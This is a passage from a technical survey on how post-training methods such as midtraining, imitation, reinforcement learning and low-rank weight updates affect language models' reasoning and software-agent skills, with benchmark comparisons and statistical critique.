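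A student model's skill also depends on what it learned before training on its teacher's output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold called SWE-agent. Three versions of Qwen2.5-72B learned from essentially the same set of its trajectories. After this training, the base model solved 38.0%, the version midtrained on rebuilt workflows 46.4%, and Kimi-Dev 48.6%. With the teacher held constant, differences in earlier training changed the score by about ten points.

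Still, the first model in the chain must have had no agent to imitate. It may have learned from people who recorded their own sessions or wrote demonstrations. *daVinci-Dev* notes that expert trajectories are expensive to collect, but a developer might need relatively few. If the first agents learned this way, post-training supplied a good part of the missing information.

Midtraining data can also describe procedures without showing anyone carrying them out. In *SPT*, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) midtrained three small base models on about 348 million tokens from 38,040 public "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent can use to do a type of task. For comparison, they midtrained other copies on the same amount of general text or agent trajectories. After fine-tuning, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 28.5 on four tool-use tests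 without midtraining, 33.3 with general text, 44.1 with trajectories and 53.5 with skills.

This is evidence that data other than records of agents at work can also prepare a model to act as an agent. The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, because the two kinds of data covered different subjects. Household and other physical tasks made up 44% of the trajectory tokens, and code, terminal and database work made up only 11%, whereas 36% of the instruction packages were about code and software. The tests also did not include long interactive sessions, and many questions in one of them, APTBench, have faulty answers.

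Language models may have written some of the packages that Sun and colleagues describe as human-written. The number of skills on the public registry npm grew from about 170,000 to 1.64 million between February and June 2026, so language models probably wrote many of those now in circulation. Sun and colleagues took their packages from another site and tried to remove automatically generated ones, but such a filter will miss some. Instructions written by a model would raise the same question about teachers.

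The remaining possibility is that the first teachers learned from their own successes. A developer can let a base model attempt tasks in a format it handles well and train it on the attempts that pass the tests, or use RL to much the same effect. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The stage 2 checkpoint in ASAP's study, which had not yet trained on trajectories, solved about one task in ten. At that rate, about 50,000 attempts would yield 5,000 successful trajectories, roughly the number in the set from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. NVIDIA's midtraining data include more than a million trajectories, so a large developer could clearly run 50,000 attempts.

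The ASAP model had help, since a post-trained agent took the first three steps of each attempt. Earlier base models were also weaker, and the first successes would have come mostly on easy tasks. A fixed procedure like Agentless can avoid some of these problems. People choose the order of the steps, the model carries them out one at a time, and tests identify the repairs that work. Kimi-Dev suggests that this kind of practice prepares a model for full sessions. It does not show a model learning without a teacher, because DeepSeek R1 supplied its first examples of reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied its agent trajectories.

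Anthropic has not published the training data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot tell how much that teacher model learned from human demonstrations and how much from its own successful attempts. If it learned mainly from its own attempts, the actions came from a model trained largely on human text, and the tests showed which ones to repeat.

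## How much later training has to teach: small datasets, small weight changes and information limits

When a model acquires a skill after very little training, we can infer that it probably had most of the skill already only if a skill it lacked would have needed much more training. Lambert's case for elicitation rests on this inference, but new skills don't always need much training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used just 2,048 examples to teach a small model a strategy that RL did not find by itself. A model may also learn a skill quickly because it already has the parts of that skill, even if it can't yet combine them.

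### Few demonstrations

LIMA proposed in 2023 that later training mainly teaches a style of response, an idea that became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its main evidence was a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 selected examples. That model was a conversational assistant, which can improve a good deal through style alone, but a change in style doesn't help a debugging agent pass tests.

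In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with agents. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 78 demonstrations of software and research work, in which GPT-5 acted as the agent and four PhD students worked alongside it. GLM-4.5's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A copy fine-tuned instead on 10,000 demonstrations from an existing programming dataset reached only 47.8%.

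The dataset was larger than the number of demonstrations suggests, because they averaged 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. More importantly, GLM-4.5 was already a post-trained agent, so the experiment shows how little data can adapt an existing agent, but not how much is needed to create one.

Much of the gain may also be specific to the scaffold. Xiao and colleagues used the same command-line scaffold, SII CLI, to collect the demonstrations and to run AgencyBench. On seven scores from other benchmarks, fine-tuning raised the average from 42.1% to 45.6% with the scaffold, and from 48.7% to about 50% without it. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5 did worse with the scaffold than without it, which suggests that it used the scaffold badly and that the demonstrations partly taught it to use the scaffold better.

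The comparison with larger datasets has a similar weakness. Fine-tuning on 7,610 web-research demonstrations lowered the AgencyBench score to 36.7%, and fine-tuning on 260 programming sessions lowered it to 29.2%. Since the smaller dataset did more harm, the match between the data and the test probably matters more than the number of examples. Xiao and colleagues' example query, a five-stage project to build the board game Gomoku, closely matches one of the ten benchmark tasks.

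### Getting more from a base model without retraining it

A more direct test leaves the weights alone. Changing the format of a task already has a large effect on base models, and changing how they choose their tokens does too. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, replaced a base model's usual distribution over whole responses, p(x), with

q(x) = p(x)^α / Z,

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely responses even more likely. No reward or answer key is involved.

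This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model has four possible responses. One starts by running the tests and has a probability of 0.4, and the other three start by rewriting the file and have probabilities of 0.2 each. With α = 2, the first response has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the other three have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the sampler starts by running the tests 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the same factor squares the total probability of each first step, which gives weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the sampler starts by running the tests only 31% of the time.

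Z is a sum over every possible response, so Karan and Du could not calculate it. Their sampler instead generates a block of text, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the base model's probabilities for both versions. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block. The table shows single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths (MATH500), the short programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex (HumanEval), and science questions (GPQA).

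| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of RL's gain on MATH500, and low temperature alone recovered two thirds of it. Much of RL's effect here was evidently to favour responses to which the base model already gave high probability. The HumanEval result is less impressive than it looks, because the RL-trained model was trained only on maths. One of the other two models in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was not a base model.

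The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) again takes its motivating example from MATH500.

All of Karan and Du's tasks end after one reply. An agent that rewrote an early command would have to restore the machine to its earlier state and run every later command again. The method also helps only when likely responses tend to be good ones. Qin and colleagues found that base models usually respond badly to a failed test, so making their likely responses even more likely might make this problem more common.

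Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, changed a base model's internal activations instead. They ran the base model alongside a version trained to reason at length. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, a classifier used the trained model's internal state to identify the kind of reasoning step under way, such as checking a result. The researchers then added a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations and had the base model generate the token. The method needed only 5 to 15 such vectors for each pair of models.

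For four models trained with RL, this closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base and trained versions, with interventions at 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random for two of the model pairs, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors made the base models worse. On the two harder sets of problems, where RL had achieved most, the share closed was lower, at between 49% and 60% for the two larger models.

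The base models relied on the trained model to determine when to apply the vectors, which the researchers had fitted to predict the trained model's tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. Knowing when to rerun a test or abandon a hypothesis is a large part of debugging skill, so this result fits composition at least as well as sharpening.

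For four models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the method closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues think this suggests that imitation teaches new ways of reasoning, though they acknowledge that their vectors may have captured the changes badly. If the difference carries over from maths to agentic tasks, imitating a stronger agent's trajectories may teach more than RL does.

### Changing very few weights

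*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on MATH500. The most likely token differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, and the RL-trained model's token was nearly always among the base model's top five. Substituting the RL-trained model's tokens into the base model's output at those positions reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly.

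The exact match is expected because both models always picked their most likely token, so replacing every token on which they differed recreates the RL-trained model's answer. The small number of replacements is more informative. Still, a few tokens can greatly change what an agent does. In the sales example, an agent that reruns the tests and one that submits an untested fix may differ in a single command.

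The changes to the weights can be small too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA's matrices A and B together hold 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that rank-1 RL did as well in maths as RL that trained all the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, rank 1 meant about 3 million trainable numbers. Akgül and colleagues trained similar adapters, with under 0.5% of the model's parameters, to imitate RL-trained models on 100 problems. The resulting models matched the RL-trained models' maths scores.

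Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cut the number of trained parameters much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It splits each weight matrix into its main directions, mixes those directions in fixed random ways, and learns only how strongly to apply each mixture. Every layer can share these learned numbers. Training just 13 of them (26 bytes) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%.

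The starting score of 76% exaggerates the gain. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, in figures taken from another team's evaluation, and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Harder benchmarks give better evidence that training so few numbers helps. The average across six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when every weight was trained, so 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the full gain.

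Such a small update can store little new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that RL may have changed only its style, for instance by encouraging longer answers. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced RL's usual learning procedure with a search over the values of one to eight TinyLoRA numbers. They tried different values, counted correct answers and used a statistical model to choose which values to try next. Across ten models from four families, searching over up to four numbers generally matched or beat training the same numbers with RL. At this scale, training amounts to choosing among variants close to the original model.

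| Study | What was small | Starting models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 78 demonstrations | Post-trained | Agent tasks, plus coding and tool use |
| Karan and Du | No training | Two base, one post-trained | Maths, short programs, science and general requests |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 5 to 15 vectors | Base | Maths |
| Akgül and colleagues | 100 problems, under 0.5% of parameters | Base | Maths |
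| Thinking Machines | About 3 million numbers | Base | Maths, for the RL results |
| Morris and colleagues | As few as 13 numbers | Mostly post-trained | Maths |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 1 to 8 numbers | Base and post-trained | Maths |

Only one of these studies tested agents, and it started from a model that was already an agent. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applied TinyLoRA to a robot's control model to change how high the robot carries objects, rather than to teach it a new task. Maths is also an unusually favourable case, because textbooks and websites show complete solutions far more often than complete debugging sessions.

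### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines also gives a theoretical argument for why so few weights are enough. In the usual form of RL, an update is the direction in weight space that would make the model's attempt more likely, multiplied by the attempt's advantage. The attempt determines the direction, and only the advantage depends on the reward, so an update can contain no more information about the reward than the advantage does.

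For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, one result carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because a result that is nearly always "fail" is easy to predict. At a success rate of 50%, 100,000 attempts therefore supply at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. At 1%, they supply about one kilobyte, and at zero they supply nothing.

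Demonstrations can supply far more information than RL rewards. Thinking Machines puts the loss on typical text at around 1 bit per token. On that assumption, 10,000 demonstrations with 5,000 trained tokens each contain 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, which is 500 times the larger of the two RL figures. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned through RL without prior fine-tuning, made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards supplied at most about 0.7 megabytes.

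The comparison does not rule out learning a skill as complex as debugging from a few kilobytes of rewards, because the two figures measure different things. The demonstration figure is the information a model would need to memorize the text, including incidental wording, and the part that concerns the skill may be much smaller. Thinking Machines also limits its claim to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and notes that RL could extract more information if it also trained the model to predict its observations.

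The bound covers only information about the reward. In a maths problem the model writes the whole attempt, but an agent's attempt also contains output from the machine. If successful repairs of the sales program all work around the fifty-line limit, training makes those workarounds more likely in that setting. An agent's updates can therefore carry information about its environment as well as about the reward.

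A small amount of information can also have large effects. The instruction "Answer in French" takes only a few bytes but changes nearly every word of a reply. It works because the model already knows French, so the example supports the sharpening position. But the bound leaves room for a stronger possibility, because a reward can select a rare behaviour that the model then builds on.

Suppose a useful first step appears once in a thousand attempts. Singling it out takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Once training has made that step common, a second step that builds on it may also appear once in a thousand attempts, and so on. After ten such rounds, about 100 bits of information from rewards have selected a sequence that the starting model would have produced once in 10³⁰ attempts, too rarely for anyone to find by sampling that model.

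Real training is much less efficient than this, and it works only if the model sometimes produces each new step and gets rewarded for it. Still, the calculation shows that a limit of a few kilobytes does not rule out capability expansion. The limit does make it unlikely that pass-or-fail rewards supplied a large store of facts, such as the options of hundreds of commands. An agent must have learned most of those from text or from the output of the machines it used.

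### When written instructions add little

Putting instructions in the prompt is an even lighter form of teaching. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public packages of instructions for software work. They wrote ten tasks for each package and ran every task with and without it, using four combinations of model and scaffold. On average, the models passed 76.6% of checks without the packages and 76.9% with them.

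For 92 of the 98 packages, the effect was not statistically significant. Each package was tested on only ten tasks, so some of the 92 may have real effects. Some of the other six may be flukes, since a 5% significance threshold would flag up to about five of the 98 by chance even if none had any effect. But the most helpful package raised the score on its tasks by 17.7 points, clearly because it told agents about a software library that the tasks expected. Without the package, half the runs wrote their own code instead of adding the library. A harmful package lowered scores by 17 points, and in session records, agents followed a package's templates over the task's own instructions.

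Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, found a similar pattern in 180 runs on 15 CTF challenges. In each run, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 received one of four levels of documentation, from 591 tokens of tool descriptions to 36,001 tokens that added attack templates and lessons from earlier sessions. The success rate rose with each level, from 77.8% to 86.7%, but the 8.9-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.71; 95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6 points).

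That interval is too wide to show that documentation doesn't help. With 45 runs at each level, the study could easily have missed a real gain of nine points; a reliable test would need nearly 300. The agent also had little room to improve. Chacko and colleagues cite a broader benchmark in which instruction packages raised success rates by 16.2 points on average, with 51.9 in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. They suggest that agents need less written guidance when their tools return quick, precise feedback.

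These small effects have two possible explanations. Capable agents may already have learned what the instructions contain, which would fit the idea that later training has little to add. Or the instructions may not convey the skill, because a list of debugging steps does not cover what a particular error implies about the next command. In that case, agents might still have much to learn from practice.

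The same text can have different effects in a prompt and in training. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded on 51.4% of tasks without help. Adding summaries to its prompt during the task lowered this to 49.3%, while using the same summaries to make small updates to its weights raised it to 54.3%. The differences are only a few points, but they suggest that a model may still learn from text that doesn't help it in a prompt.

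Sun and colleagues' midtraining experiment also suggests that written instructions can teach something, since training on packages of this kind helped small base models far more than training on the same amount of general text. Capable agents may gain little from similar packages because they have already learned most of what they contain. A direct test would put the same packages in the prompts of weak and strong agents. If only the weak agents improved, prior knowledge would be the better explanation. The test would not show whether the strong agents got that knowledge from pretraining or post-training, because they have been through both.

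## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

The amount of training a model needs is only indirect evidence of what the training does. A more direct test is to compare the model before and after RL on the same tasks, with many attempts at each. If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the earlier version should catch up as the number of attempts grows. It usually does on maths problems and short programs, but often doesn't on long agentic tasks. The result on long tasks is harder to interpret, because an agent that gets most steps right can still fail on every attempt it is practical to run.

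### Maths and short programs

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test. They compared four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other developers had trained using RL and no fine-tuning. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL versions did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts on all six maths benchmarks and then moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its RL version.

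Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
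| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt (pass@1), while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts slowly fell. After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones.

The evidence that RL failed to expand coverage is more consistent than the evidence that RL reduced coverage. On an easier benchmark, MATH500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.4%. Three of the six RL methods that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the new Omni-MATH problems.

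The same pattern appears when results are compared problem by problem. Of 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, an instruction-tuned model solved 23, and its RL version solved 19 of those and one other.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. For 24 of 25 school maths problems and 5 of 6 competition problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where guessing is even less plausible because a program has to pass every test.

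However, a base model's coverage does not limit every kind of later training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored well above its base model, however many attempts each was given. Imitation had apparently added abilities that RL had not. Yue and colleagues also suggest that RL might do more when a model can act repeatedly and respond to its environment, which none of their tasks allowed.

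### What a penalty for change allows

Li and Liu's formula gives the ideal result of RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It shows why the starting model might catch up with the trained one. With a penalty strength (β) of 0.2 and a reward of 1 for success, training multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or about 148. This raises a success rate of 1% to about 60% but leaves a rate of zero unchanged.

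Under the formula, training raises the success rate on every problem that the starting model sometimes solves, so pass@k should rise at every k. Any fall in coverage must come from ways real training differs from this ideal. Real training reinforces only the correct answers in a small group of attempts, so a common method can crowd out a rare one that the model needs for other problems. Yue and colleagues got slightly better coverage when they sampled 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8. That fits this explanation, but the 32-attempt run was also shorter, and coverage tends to fall as training continues.

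The penalty is probably not what limits models in practice. Yue and colleagues' main runs had no penalty, and when they added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same while pass@128 fell sharply. At that β, the factor in the formula is e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. In the ideal case, RL could turn almost any chance of success into near certainty, but a real model has to produce a success before RL can reward it.

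### Problems just out of reach

Some researchers object that Yue and colleagues chose the wrong tasks. Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model to combine string functions, argue that base models catch up with RL-trained ones only on tasks they already do well, where RL can add little. *ProRL* (2025) makes a related argument for running RL much longer than usual. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built the arithmetic problems about zoos and schools, ProRL's successes came on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models were weak.

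Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling problem difficulty at each stage. They pretrained small models on problems with two to ten operations, then ran RL on harder or easier sets. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. When the RL problems were much too hard, the gains disappeared, presumably because the model had too few successes to learn from.

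Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves. This can extend the range of problems the model can solve in stages, although each stage starts from something it can already do.

They also compared RL with midtraining on the same 11-to-14-operation problems, with equal compute. Midtraining followed by a little RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length, but spending more of the budget on RL worked better on the longest problems. A mixture of the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on those problems, so even where RL clearly extended what the models could do, it worked better after midtraining on next-token prediction.

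These models had only 100 million parameters, and the longest problems used the same arithmetic operations as the shortest. The models learned to organize more of those operations correctly. This supports the composition position, and several other studies have tried to find out when RL can teach a model to combine skills.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned to combine string functions could also combine skills in a different task without practice at combining them there, as long as it knew the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a stricter condition when they ran RL on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. RL helped considerably if the model's fine-tuning data had included two-part problems, but it brought no improvement if the data had included only single problems, even though the model could do every part separately.

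Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are in tension. The difficulty of the RL tasks may explain this. A model with no practice at combining skills may occasionally complete two steps by luck, but rarely three to five, and RL needs some successes to reinforce. Running RL on two-part problems first, without any two-part demonstrations, would test this explanation.

Practice on two-part problems can help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one became a value in the next. Compared with RL on ordinary problems, RL on these pairs raised average accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers to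 reach a target. After training with RL alone, their models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models remained weak on some structures even when the number of nested steps was the same.

The results in *OMEGA* (2025) look less favourable to the view that RL adds abilities. RL models often scored above 69% on separate maths skills but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Their scores also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. But the models in the combination tests had been trained with RL only on the separate skills, and Yuan and colleagues had also found that such training does not teach a model to combine skills. The near-zero scores on new strategies are stronger evidence for the sharpening position, because combining familiar methods would not be enough to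 solve those problems.

### Five questions gained and one lost

Zhai and colleagues extended the dispute to agents by comparing RL and SFT on the same problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool that returned paragraphs from a set of ten, two of them relevant. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 200 demonstrations and trained another with RL on the same 200 questions, rewarding each correct final answer.

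The tests had three sets of 100 problems. The first contained maths problems, with no search tool. The second required two searches that the agent could make in either order. In the third, the agent needed the result of one search to make the next, as in the question about the nationality of a film's director. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching.

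| Problems | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, RL gained five questions and lost one, while SFT gained three and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do and that SFT reduced it.

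The first half of that conclusion needs more evidence. If RL had made no real difference, each question whose result changed would have been equally likely to be gained or lost, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The maths results show how easily such changes arise. RL gained three maths problems and lost three without any maths training, and SFT on search questions raised the maths total by five, more than RL's net gain of four on the dependent searches. Combining both sets of search questions gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, but Zhai and colleagues don't base their claim on that comparison.

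The difference between the two training methods is clearer. On the dependent searches, the RL version solved nine questions that the SFT version never solved, and the SFT version solved only one that the RL version didn't. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The evidence that SFT made the starting model worse is weak, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three to seven about 34% of the time.

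The SFT result also depends on the demonstrations, which Zhai and colleagues built from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs were relevant. After fine-tuning on them, the agent used an average of only 14.7 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 after RL. This shows a risk of imitating a narrow set of examples, but it does not conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that a student model can gain coverage from a strong teacher.

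More varied attempts may also explain some of RL's advantage over the starting model. On the dependent searches, RL slightly lowered the single-attempt success rate, from 36.3% to 33.5%, and the RL version moved ahead only after about four attempts. An agent whose attempts vary more can solve more questions at least once without getting better at any of them.

Zhai and colleagues say RL reweights the agent's existing strategies. The RL-trained model benefited no more from a third search than the starting model did. Reweighting can still look like a new ability when the number of attempts is limited. If RL raises the success rate on a question from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 96%.

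The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment also provides little evidence about what pretraining had contributed. It shows what one round of RL added to a model that had been through several stages of training.

### Why long tasks blur the distinction

Suppose a task has fifty steps, and an agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about once in 70,000 attempts. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 36% of attempts. With 128 attempts, the second agent would almost certainly solve the task at least once, while the first would almost certainly fail every time.

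If RL raised an agent's success rate on each step of a long task from 80% to 98%, the usual test would count this as a new ability, because the agent could now complete a task it could not complete before in any feasible number of attempts. But the agent could already perform each step 80% of the time. Supporters of the sharpening view can therefore argue that RL only made existing abilities more reliable, while supporters of the teaching view argue that it added the ability to complete the task, even though both agree on the measurements.

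RL could not produce this improvement by training the agent only on the fifty-step task, because successes would be too rare to learn from. On a ten-step version, the same agent would succeed 11% of the time, so about 60% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success. Training on short tasks could make the steps reliable enough for longer ones, much as Zhang and colleagues' models progressed from moderately long problems to the longest.

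An agent can also improve on long tasks even if its first attempt at each step is no better. If it still gets 20% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, 98% of steps end up correct, and the success rate is again 36%. The repairs take extra turns, so the agent should have an advantage only if it has enough time to make them.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, names that Qwen uses for post-trained models, to write programs with test feedback, call software tools, query databases and cross a grid in a game called FrozenLake. On all four kinds of task, and on Terminal-Bench, the RL versions stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This gives broader evidence than Zhai and colleagues' five questions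 did that agents can keep an advantage from RL even when both versions get many attempts.

The advantage disappeared when the agents had few turns. The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@8 scores with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number.

| Task | Quarter of turns: before RL | After RL | All turns: before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with test feedback | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
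| Software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |

Zhu and colleagues then gave both versions the same unfinished attempts and compared their next actions. They could measure an action's quality exactly in FrozenLake, and they used the number of tests passed to measure it in the programming task. The RL version chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations.

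The result reversed after an error. The researchers created errors by making a bad move in the game or by having a smaller model damage the program. The RL version then chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases. It recovered to complete the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. In FrozenLake, the rates were 51.3% and 38.6%.

This is some of the most direct evidence of what RL adds to debugging. The base models in ASAP often ran a test but made no useful edit when it failed, and Zhu and colleagues' agents improved most in that kind of situation. But their starting models could already recover from some errors, so RL strengthened this skill rather than creating it. The errors were also artificial, and an agent may find its own mistakes harder to notice.

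Part of the pattern came from how the agents were trained. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during RL and compared the resulting agents with ones always trained on the full number. Agents trained with varied turns scored 7.5 points higher on average when given a quarter of the turns, and at least as well on average when given all of them. They had less opportunity to rely on repairs during training, so their early decisions mattered more. RL evidently does not have to produce agents that need many turns, although the standard method did here.

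On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to produce the RL version's actions. Individually, those actions were only somewhat less likely under the starting model than its own actions. Over a whole successful attempt, the differences in reasoning and actions added up, making the RL version about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times as likely as the starting model to write the exact text of that attempt.

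This ratio greatly overstates the difference in ability, because many different texts can solve the same task. An agent that varies how it explains each command may often repair the program while almost never reproducing a particular attempt. The calculation still shows how each action in an attempt can be plausible even though the starting model would almost never produce the whole attempt.

### Software agents trained without demonstrations

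If an agent improves through RL without first imitating someone else's sessions, the improvement must come from its own attempts. Together AI and a team called Agentica tested this in *DeepSWE* (2025) by training Qwen3-32B with only RL, although the starting model had already been through general post-training. According to *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training and 42.2% afterwards, with no stronger model as a teacher. A smaller agent trained similarly, SkyRL-Agent-14B, improved only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

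DeepSWE solved 71.0% of the tasks at least once in sixteen attempts. To tell whether RL expanded the range of tasks it could solve, we would need to give Qwen3-32B sixteen attempts in the same scaffold. The rise from 23.0% to 42.2% shows that a large gain doesn't require demonstrations, but it is equally consistent with RL adding new abilities or making existing ones more reliable.

Imitation has produced better results from the same starting model. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists several agents built from Qwen3-32B with different training.

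| Agent | Training | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Best choice from sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-SWE | RL | 39.4% | – |
| DeepSWE | RL | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| SWE-Lego | SFT | 52.6% | 58.8% |
| FrogBoss | SFT and RL | 54.6% | – |

The last column gives scores for systems that make sixteen attempts and select one to submit. DeepSWE and SWE-Lego scored almost the same this way, although SWE-Lego scored ten points higher with a single attempt. DeepSWE could evidently produce many of the same repairs as SWE-Lego, but less reliably. However, the agents' training tasks and selection methods may have differed, so the similar scores could be partly coincidence.

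RL can also improve an agent that has already learned from demonstrations. It raised the *SWE-Master* agents' scores from 27.6% to 33.4% at 4 billion parameters and from 57.8% to 61.4% at 32 billion. These gains are smaller than DeepSWE's, but the agents had less room to improve on the skills that demonstrations teach easily.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) shows more specifically what changes by comparing session records from 420 attempts at the start of an RL run with records from 420 at the end. The last two rows of the table instead compare groups of eight attempts from the first and last thirds of the run.

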